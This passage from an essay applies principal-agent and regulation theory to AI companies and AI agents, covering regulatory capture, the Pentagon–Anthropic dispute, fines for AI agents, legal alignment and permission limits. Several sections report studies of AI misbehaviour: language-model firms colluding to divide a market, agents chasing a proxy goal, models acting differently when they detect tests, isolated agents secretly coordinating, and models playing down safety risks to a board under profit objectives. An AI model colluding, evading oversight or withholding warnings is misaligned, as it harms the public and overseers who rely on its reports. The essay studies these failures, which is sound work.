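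A better reply to the objection is that companies depend on privileges that only a state can grant. For example, a bankrupt shareholder's creditors can't seize the company's factory. Pargendler (2026) explains in *Deprogramming Corporations* that private contracts couldn't create this protection, because it changes the rights of creditors who never agreed to it. Legislatures once granted corporate charters individually, for public purposes, and often barred a company from working outside its state or doing anything its charter didn't mention. On this view, a charter is a conditional grant, and the public may ask for something in return.

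Modern charters have very few conditions. States replaced individual grants with general incorporation laws, partly to stop corruption, and now almost anyone can form a company for any lawful business by filing a form and paying a fee. Such a charter implies that the company must obey the law, but hardly that it must serve the public. It is also unclear which public it would serve. Many of America's largest companies are chartered in Delaware, so they would be Delaware's agents if a charter made a company the agent of whoever granted it. Pargendler notes that small states do well in the market for charters partly because few of the people a company affects live there.

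A licence can require a company to serve the public interest. American broadcasters must do so to keep theirs, and in 1969 the Supreme Court held in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* that the government could require a broadcaster to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for its community. The court's reason was that the airwaves had room for only a few stations. American AI developers need no licence to train or sell a model, so the government has no comparable grant to attach conditions to. Even when it does, courts limit what it can demand in return. For example, it can't require a company to stay silent about the government's mistakes.

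### How shareholders became the principal

Critics of agency theory argue that treating shareholders as the principal is itself a political choice. Pargendler traces Jensen and Meckling's 1976 article to a lecture commissioned to rebut campaigners for corporate social responsibility. Jensen and Meckling originally meant to formalise, in economic terms, Milton Friedman's argument that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits. Friedman had called executives the agents of shareholders, and they kept the word, although directors are not legally the shareholders' agents. Pargendler thinks that using this vocabulary settled whom a company should serve without argument.

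Hill (2024), in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, is more concerned with agency theory's effects. Its focus on managers who cheat investors draws attention away from companies' economic power and the harm they do to outsiders. It also leaves corporate law little to do beyond supplying default terms for private bargains. Before the 1970s, many American scholars saw the large company as a social institution and its managers as "corporate statesmen" with a public role. Others objected that such managers answered to nobody.

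A theory with a political origin can still be right. Jensen and Meckling abandoned part of Friedman's case when they concluded that firms don't maximise profits, and Pargendler accepts that managers' abuse of other people's money is a real problem. There is also an argument for putting shareholders first: workers and lenders can renegotiate when their contracts end, but shareholders' money stays in the company, so shareholders most need the protection of corporate law. Other laws can protect workers and the environment. Jensen added in 2001 that a manager with several aims, and no rule for trading them off, can justify almost any decision.

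Against this defence, Pargendler argues that companies use their political power to weaken those other laws. How well the division of labour works therefore depends on whether regulators act for the public.

### From voters to engineers

The public can't instruct a company directly. Voters elect a legislature, which creates a regulator. The regulator supervises the company, whose managers direct the engineers who run the tests. Something can go wrong at every step between the voters and the engineers.

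| Link | What can be lost |
| --- | --- |
| Public to legislature | Voters judge a whole record every few years, so a vote says almost nothing about safety testing |
| Legislature to regulator | The law leaves hard choices open, and the agency may lack money, staff or independence |
| Regulator to firm | The agency can't see how carefully the firm works |
| Firm to employees | Deadlines and bonuses may reward finished tests more than discovered faults |

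The second link can be weak by design. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who wrote that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". Moe argued that a law's opponents usually have enough votes to bargain over the agency that will enforce it, and they bargain for one that can't do much. Expertise is also scarce. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

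Losses at different links don't always accumulate. An engineer who dreads an accident may test more thoroughly than the law or the managers require. But an engineer can't make up for a regulator that has started to serve the industry's interests.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Much of this regulatory capture happens because each company has far more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20m each and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain $200m and the companies would lose $100m, so the rule is worth having. But each company would pay up to $20m to stop it, while few people would put much effort into defending a $2 saving.

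Laffont and Tirole modelled a subtler form of capture in 1991, in which the agency hides information from the legislature. In the sea-wall example, a low-cost builder kept $1m because the government couldn't tell that its costs were low. Suppose an official discovers the true costs. An honest report would save taxpayers $1m, so the builder would pay up to $1m for silence, perhaps by offering the official a well-paid job later. The legislature can reward the official for honest reports, or it can offer contracts that leave the builder less extra profit to protect, which also weakens its incentive to cut costs. The risk of capture is therefore another reason to settle for incomplete alignment.

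Capture is easier to allege than to prove. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers who left America's financial regulator for private law firms. In general, these lawyers had been tougher on companies than their colleagues had, perhaps to show off their skill. This is evidence against the idea that they went easy on companies to get those jobs.

In AI, dependence on the industry's knowledge may matter more than jobs. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns of a "dangerous dynamic" when only a few self-interested companies know the risks and legislators have to rely on them. It mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license advanced AI, and that licensing could strengthen a handful of rich companies. Altman may have been sincere, but legislators would find it hard to tell, because he could have made the same request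 out of self-interest.

### When principals disagree

Even honest regulators may want different things. Suppose a privacy agency fines a company $3m for keeping data on its users' race, and an equality agency fines it $3m if it can't show that its system treats races equally, which it can't do without that data. The company pays $3m whatever it does, so the fines cancel out and it makes the same choice it would have made with no law. If one agency doubles its fine, the other has a reason to do the same.

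Something similar has happened in the American government. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can, while a presidential order required them to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups fairly. Guha and colleagues cite a finding that 21 of 25 agencies struggled with these assessments because of data problems.

Principals can weaken each other's incentives even when they aren't direct opponents. Avinash Dixit showed in the 1990s that when several principals each reward an agent for a different task without coordinating, the agent's overall incentives are weaker than a single principal would choose. Each principal tries to draw effort away from the others' tasks, and these attempts partly cancel out. A company that answers to shareholders, the EU, the US federal government and several states may therefore respond weakly to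 all of them.

### Rules that miss their aim

Guha and colleagues describe two ways AI regulation can itself be misaligned. A *regulatory mismatch* is a gap between the harm that worries people and what the rule makes companies do. A *value conflict* arises when a rule serves one public aim at the expense of another, as can happen between protecting privacy and detecting bias. They apply these ideas to the four most common proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

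| Proposal | How it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the required information, and officials may be unable to verify it |
| Registration | The criteria for registering a model may not match how dangerous it is, and developers may evade them |
| Licensing | It is hard to set standards for a model without knowing its use, and a licence may keep out smaller rivals |
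| Auditing | Auditors may have no agreed criteria, and may depend on the companies they audit |

A mismatch can arise even when companies comply willingly. American employment guidance treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the majority. Many developers of hiring software have adopted this figure as their target. They often reach it by discarding any information that correlates strongly with race or sex, which might include the best predictor of job performance. The software then meets the target but may judge everyone less accurately, which isn't obviously fairer.

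One of their examples is now dated. They doubted that restricting language models would do much to prevent biological weapons, because Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those chatbots gave in a well-known study. That study used 2023 models, and today's are far more capable. They wanted regulators to ask how much danger a model adds to what is already available, which is still the right question, but the answer may have changed.

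They still see a role for government in AI. They recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that officials oversee outside auditors, so that the government learns more before it commits to heavier rules. California's incident reports and Illinois's audits are partial steps in this direction.

### Paying private regulators

A government that lacks expertise could get it from private regulators. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set safety targets and require AI companies to buy the services of licensed private regulators, which would compete to develop better ways of checking compliance. This adds another party whose interests must be aligned, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, find that the obvious way to pay these regulators defeats the purpose of using them.

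In their model, private regulators choose whether to pay for good detection methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. In an invented example, good methods cost $1m per company, and a regulator without them detects nothing. Companies behave safely if their regulator has good methods and recklessly if it doesn't.

Suppose the government pays a regulator $5m for each unsafe company it catches, and good inspection methods cost $1m. A regulator that buys them deters its companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses $1m. A regulator with poor methods also catches nobody but loses nothing, so no regulator buys good methods and the companies stay reckless. A regulator with good methods earns the bounty only when they fail to deter companies from misbehaving.

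Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the payment is $3m and good methods cost $1m. A good regulator keeps $2m, while a poor one keeps the full $3m unless the government discovers its failure, so good methods are worth buying if the government discovers more than a third of such failures. Without this check, the payment would give regulators no reason to improve, because poor ones would keep it too. The government therefore can't delegate regulation entirely, because it needs enough expertise to notice what private regulators miss. Bova and colleagues also warn that very generous payments can slow companies down where the risks are low.

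### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In these examples the government at least knows what the public wants. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic each claimed to be protecting the public from the other's mistake. They also had a contract, so there was no question that the company had agreed to work for the state.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms for military users of its model, Claude, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

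The Pentagon's argument was about who should have authority over the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Congress can also pass a law if it thinks the armed forces have too much freedom.

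Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. But Anthropic believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and it knew the model's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. It also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Neither side was necessarily acting only in the public interest. Refusing may have helped Anthropic's reputation, and any buyer would prefer a product without restrictions.

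The government went beyond changing suppliers by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and declaring the company a supply-chain risk. That label is for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The government applied it under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions.

On 27 August the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge noted that days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had considered treating it as essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude. But the judge also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so the order gave Anthropic no right to keep the contract.

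On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas, one of the two judges in the majority, as saying at the hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". This concern is about whether the model is aligned with the government as its principal.

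On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in late November. Neither court decided which side was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that wasn't their job.

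### Agreeing on a rule or on an aim

People who disagree about aims can often agree on a rule. Cass Sunstein called such compromises "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. A senator worried about terrorism, another worried about China and an insurer worried about claims might all support a law that makes developers test whether their models help to build weapons, without agreeing on what AI is for. To be aligned with the public in the fuller sense, a developer would also need to know how the public weighs privacy against fairness, or speed against caution, and would have to make those tradeoffs itself if the public hasn't decided.

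Control also does less damage than alignment when the principal is bad. If a captured regulator writes a bad rule, critics can read it, and a firm that merely complies will do only what the rule requires, whereas a firm that had adopted the regulator's aims would pursue them even where nobody was looking.

But a rule needs agreement too, and the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on one. Allowing "all lawful uses" would have made existing law the only limit, which is enough if the law covers the dangers. Anthropic complained that it doesn't, and where rules have gaps, somebody's aims will determine what happens. Whose aims they are matters less when nearly everyone shares them. Hardly anybody wants a chemical plant to explode, so a regulator can reasonably try to make its managers care about preventing explosions as well as follow the rules. But Americans disagree about how much surveillance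 to accept for the sake of security, so a limit passed by Congress would have a better claim to bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers than either side's idea of the public good.

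## Can institutions align AI systems, or only restrain them?

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over uses of AI that existing law may not cover. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because no instruction or reward they give a system covers every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare this with the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have long studied.

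A contract is incomplete if it doesn't state what each party should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and writing down even what they can foresee would cost too much. Suppose a company pays for each box carried across a room, and the contract doesn't mention a vase that is in the way. A human worker walks round the vase anyway, but a robot trained only to move as many boxes as possible might knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people use culture and law to supply the missing terms, and they propose research on how to build AI systems that can do the same.

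A worker might avoid breaking a vase for fear of being sacked, or because they believe it's wrong to break other people's things. Some researchers want to give AI agents a reason like the first, by surrounding them with institutions that penalise bad conduct. Others want to build laws and norms into the way AI systems make decisions.

### Fines for AI agents

*Institutional AI* relies on outside penalties because developers can't be sure what goals their training has produced. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Agents that do exactly what their developers intended can also cause harm together. For example, two agents that each try to maximise their own company's profit may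 divide a market between them.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tests the approach on this kind of collusion. Two simulated firms, each controlled by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to make of two products. If each firm specialises in one product and leaves the other to its rival, both can charge more. The experimenters ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. With no rules, the firms colluded severely in 50% of runs. A written ban on collusion in each model's instructions did not reliably reduce it. When an automated institution issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

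As with the fine for skipping the safety test, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from breaking the rule. The experimenters acknowledge that such a scheme would work on purely selfish agents that would collude without enforcement. The fines therefore align incentives, whereas suspension is a form of control.

The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so some collusion remained. The score also depends on how the firms divided the products, so it can't show whether they kept prices high in some other way. The models were small ones from 2025, and more capable models might respond differently.

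Penalties may be harder to apply to AI agents outside a simulation. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that sanctions are hard to enforce because people can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, or run it under changing identities. A judgment-proof firm can still lose the assets it has, but an agent that someone replaces after a fine may have nothing to lose. Törnberg concludes that the identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents have to be held accountable. If so, the law would reach AI agents mainly through fines and liability for companies, and would be limited by the weaknesses of both.

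Agents can also develop institutions that nobody designed. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. Törnberg wants researchers to put matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results, because rules that work for people may not work for AI agents. That would be easier than comparing human societies, which differ in many ways besides their rules.

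### Penalties that change the agent

Chai puts the institution inside a single AI system, whose parts compete for computing resources. Suppose the system could easily satisfy a user by making up a plausible answer. The part that stores facts would detect the inconsistency, and the parts that made up the answer would get fewer resources in later rounds. Honest answers would then become the better strategy. Chai calls this alignment, although it changes only the consequences of each part's choices, not what the part prefers.

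For the parts, this is incentive alignment. But users deal with the whole system, which would have a lasting tendency to answer truthfully even without outside penalties. Similarly, when a company rewards its engineers for reporting faults, each engineer responds to an incentive, but the company as a whole has a routine that finds faults, which is process alignment. So whether an institution changes an agent or only its incentives depends partly on what counts as the agent.

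Chai reports no test of whether the design makes a system more honest, and accepts that it could go wrong, for example if the parts converge on bland answers that bring no penalty to any of them. People would also still have to decide which kinds of conduct to penalise.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) start with Becker's rational offender and add an inspector who also responds to incentives. In their experiments, one language model, the solver, writes a computer program or declines to answer, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the program.

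Heavier penalties for the solver may achieve little in this arrangement. Suppose the solver gains 2 points from a careless answer and loses 10 if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains 10 points for catching a careless answer and loses 1 point for each check. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour when the auditor checks 20% of answers and 10% of answers are careless. At those rates, the solver's expected penalty for a careless answer equals the 2 points it gains, and the auditor's expected reward for a check equals the 1 point it loses.

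If the solver's penalty doubles to 20 points, it no longer gains from being careless, so it becomes careful. The auditor then finds nothing and checks less often. Once it checks only 10% of answers, the solver can be careless again without losing out. At the new balance, 10% of answers are still careless, and the larger penalty has only reduced the number of checks. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching a careless answer would have cut careless answers to 5%.

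Real models may never settle at such a balance, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards during training. A separate program tries eight reward schemes and favours those that produce the results people want, mainly correct answers and few undetected errors. They compare this method with fixed rewards and with training the solver alone.

| Training method | Wrong answers as a share of all responses |
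| --- | --- |
| Start of training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards (two versions) | 59.8% and 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards produced 52% fewer wrong answers than the best alternative. On 400 new problems from another collection, 57% of responses were wrong, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed rewards. But this was partly because the solver declined to answer much more often. It solved fewer of the new problems than the model trained with the simpler fixed rewards, and scored worse on the researchers' own measure of what people want. The researchers also trained a small model only once with each method, so some of the difference may be luck.

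Despite its title, the paper doesn't describe incentive alignment in the sense used here. Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. A penalty in training changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts after the penalties stop. The solver still gave fewer wrong answers on the 400 new problems, where it faced no penalties, whereas a firm that tested its products only to avoid fines would stop testing once the fines ended.

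The main difference between governing AI systems and governing companies is that a developer can change a model's dispositions directly, check the result and try again thousands of times. A regulator can change what a company's managers expect to happen to them, which may affect their attitudes, but it can't adjust those attitudes directly. Training also avoids the problem of the firm that can't pay. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for an AI agent need not cost any money and can be as large as the designer likes.

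The developer's power is still imperfect. The agent that ignored the coin had learned something that earned the same reward in training as the intended goal but led to different behaviour afterwards. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during a test, like good behaviour during a scheduled inspection, may not be typical. Training can change what a model tends to do, but it is hard to tell whether the result is value alignment or a habit that will fail in an unfamiliar case. The solver, for example, may have learned only to decline problems that look difficult.

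### Law as a guide to decisions

The written ban in the collusion experiment was only an instruction. A developer could go further and train a system to treat the law as a reason for its decisions, as H. L. A. Hart thought many people do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls this field legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

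The simplest version is a system that follows the rules a human would have to follow in its place. A system that markets a product would avoid fraudulent claims, even if fraud law doesn't apply to software. When no rule clearly applies, a system could reason as judges do, by comparing the new case with earlier ones or asking what a rule is for. This might help with the unforeseen danger in the safety-test example, where a manager who merely accepted the law had no rule to follow. Developers could also use legal concepts, such as the duties of an agent, as models for how AI systems should cooperate with people.

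Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal alignment, which concerns the design and operation of AI systems themselves, from regulation, which governs the people and organisations that develop and use them. They don't want legal alignment to replace regulation, and they think regulation could support it, for instance by giving researchers the access they need to test whether systems follow the law. They are somewhat encouraged by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The risks covered by both acts include conduct by advanced models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

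Their main argument for using law is its legitimacy. Companies now write most of the principles that their AI systems follow, often with little public input. In a democracy, institutions that answer to the public make the laws, which include compromises between people who disagree. An AI system that followed these laws would have a better claim to serve the public than one that followed its developer's values.

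But somebody still has to decide which laws a system should follow. The user, the people affected and the servers may all be in different countries. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. Developers will often make it unless the law gives it to someone else. The law may also permit too much. A system that did anything legal would have satisfied the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", which Anthropic refused. Kolt and colleagues therefore regard legal alignment as a lower bound and expect developers to add other safeguards.

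If legal alignment worked, a system would keep following the law when nobody enforced it, like the manager who accepts the law. This would be more than incentive alignment but less than value alignment. Developers would need a reason to build such systems, particularly when a competitor's less law-abiding product earned more. Fines and liability for companies could give them one.

The law of agency is an especially natural source of rules for AI agents. Regulated companies don't fit the legal definition of an agent, since they never agreed to act for the regulator. An AI assistant isn't a legal person and can't legally agree to anything either, but it carries out tasks for somebody. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1m on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the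 agent should ask for permission, and whether it may pass some of the work to another agent. Courts have developed principles over centuries for such questions of authority, information, loyalty and delegation.

Kolt is less optimistic about making AI agents follow those principles. The usual methods are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work well on agents that act at great speed and on a huge scale, and whose decisions can be impossible to interpret. An estate agent who cheats a client can lose the commission and get sued, but an AI agent has no commission to lose. A client can read an estate agent's letters but may be unable to follow thousands of automated transactions. The principles of agency law therefore suit AI agents better than its sanctions do. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable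 for the harm they cause.

### How much freedom to give an uncertain agent

Training and law may both leave a designer unsure how far an AI agent's aims differ from the designer's. In the first example in Bergemann and colleagues' model, a charge could cancel the agent's bias, but only if whoever set the charge knew the size of the bias. Later in the model, the designer doesn't know the size of the bias and has to decide which actions to permit.

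Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. The right order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 crates, and only the agent can observe the right number each day. Without a limit, the agent always orders too much. The hospital's loss is the square of the error, so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The hospital can't correct each order, but it can set a maximum. A low maximum limits the excess but leaves the hospital short on days when it needs a lot.

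If the agent's average excess is *b̄* and the variance of the hospital's estimate is *σ*², the best maximum is

100 − √(*b̄*² + *σ*²)

An agent that is certain to order 20 crates too many should have a maximum of 80. So should an agent that is equally likely to order 4 or 28 too many, because its average excess is only 16 but the hospital is less sure how large the excess will be. Bergemann and colleagues call a small average bias "mean alignment" and a small variance "interpretability". An improvement in either lets the designer relax the limit, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other.

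Even so, each is worth more when the designer has more of the other. The table gives the hospital's average loss in each case when it sets the best maximum.

| Average excess | Loss if the true excess is 10 above or below the average | Loss if the excess is known exactly | Gain from certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 crates | 549 | 540 | 9 |
| 15 crates | 233 | 180 | 53 |

Knowing an agent's exact bias is worth about six times as much for the better-aligned agent as for the worse one. The hospital lets the better-aligned agent make more of the decisions, so that agent's bias affects more orders. The worse agent is limited to about 70 crates whether or not the hospital knows its exact bias. Research on understanding AI systems and research on aligning them therefore each make the other more valuable.

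The hospital can do no better with a menu of permissions than with a single maximum. When the government offered a choice of contracts for the sea wall, a builder revealed its costs by choosing one. Offering the agent a choice of limits doesn't make up for what the hospital doesn't know, because an agent with a larger bias has at least as much reason to choose the looser limit.

Tests can help in another version of the model, where agents differ in ability as well as bias. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can safely give more freedom to those that do well on the tests. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the designer should give every agent the same permissions. Nobody knows which of these assumptions will fit future AI systems.

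The model is deliberately simple, and some of its results depend on how it defines its terms. For example, if the average excess is more than about a third of the range, greater uncertainty can reduce the loss, because the limit restrains the agent if its bias is large, while the hospital gains a lot if the bias is small. The comparison is between different ways of training agents, so it doesn't imply that learning about a particular agent does harm. But in the model, the right amount of control depends on how well aligned the agent is and how sure the designer can be of that, which makes it hard to treat alignment and control as rival policies.

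### When the company's aim reaches its AI

In these papers, the designer at least wants the right thing. Companies also give AI systems their own objectives, and Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested what happens when the objective is profit. Eight language models from different developers each played a financial assistant reporting to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing a possible safety problem and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one document, quarterly workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the level at which the board had to be told.

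Every model worked under three versions of the instructions. The first gave no business objective. The second set maximising profitability as the main objective and warned against both raising trivial matters and missing serious ones. The third also described the costs of each mistake. Nobody told the models to play down risks. With three documents and eight models, So ran each combination of model, document and instructions 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total.

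With the shorter profit instruction, the models accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often than with no objective. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, compared with 74.4% with no objective. The version that described the costs had a similar but smaller effect, and the models recommended telling the board in 66.0% of trials. The models also rated the same problems as less serious when they had a profit objective. They had noticed the risk, since they mentioned it in more than 99% of trials under every version.

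A second experiment with four of the models tried other objectives, without the warning about the two kinds of mistake.

| Main objective | Change in how often models dismissed the risk, compared with no objective |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Growth | +9.7 points |
| Profit | +8.3 points |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety alone | +0.6 points |

The effect of prioritising safety alone was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of prioritising profit and safety together was borderline. The paper argues that these results reveal an alignment failure rather than obedience, because models that simply followed instructions should have become more cautious when told to put safety first. But the documents were deliberately written so that a competent reviewer could read them either way, so we can't tell from the experiment which models judged the danger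 correctly. A board should still be worried that the model's description of the danger depended on what the company had asked it to maximise.

It is also unclear whether a model that does this fails only the public or the company too. It may be harming the public by doing what the company asked, like an executive whose pay depends only on the share price. But the company may not want this either, since an accident the board could have prevented is also bad for profits. A company that uses AI to read its safety reports has made the model part of its process for noticing hazards. A management-based rule could require such a process, and an inspector could find all the right documents in place, even though one sentence in the model's instructions made warnings less likely to reach the board.

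The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed their judgements, while OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss a risk. In a small follow-up, most of that increase disappeared when o4-mini reasoned for longer. No model ignored an obvious emergency, whatever its objective. The models date from 2025, and each was given only one document at a time, so the size of the effect in companies today is uncertain.

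The differences between models suggest that training can make a system resist its user's incentives, although So didn't test what caused the differences. A law could therefore require developers to check whether a business objective changes how their models report danger. An inspector could run the same check by giving a model identical documents with and without the objective, which no inspector can do with a manager.
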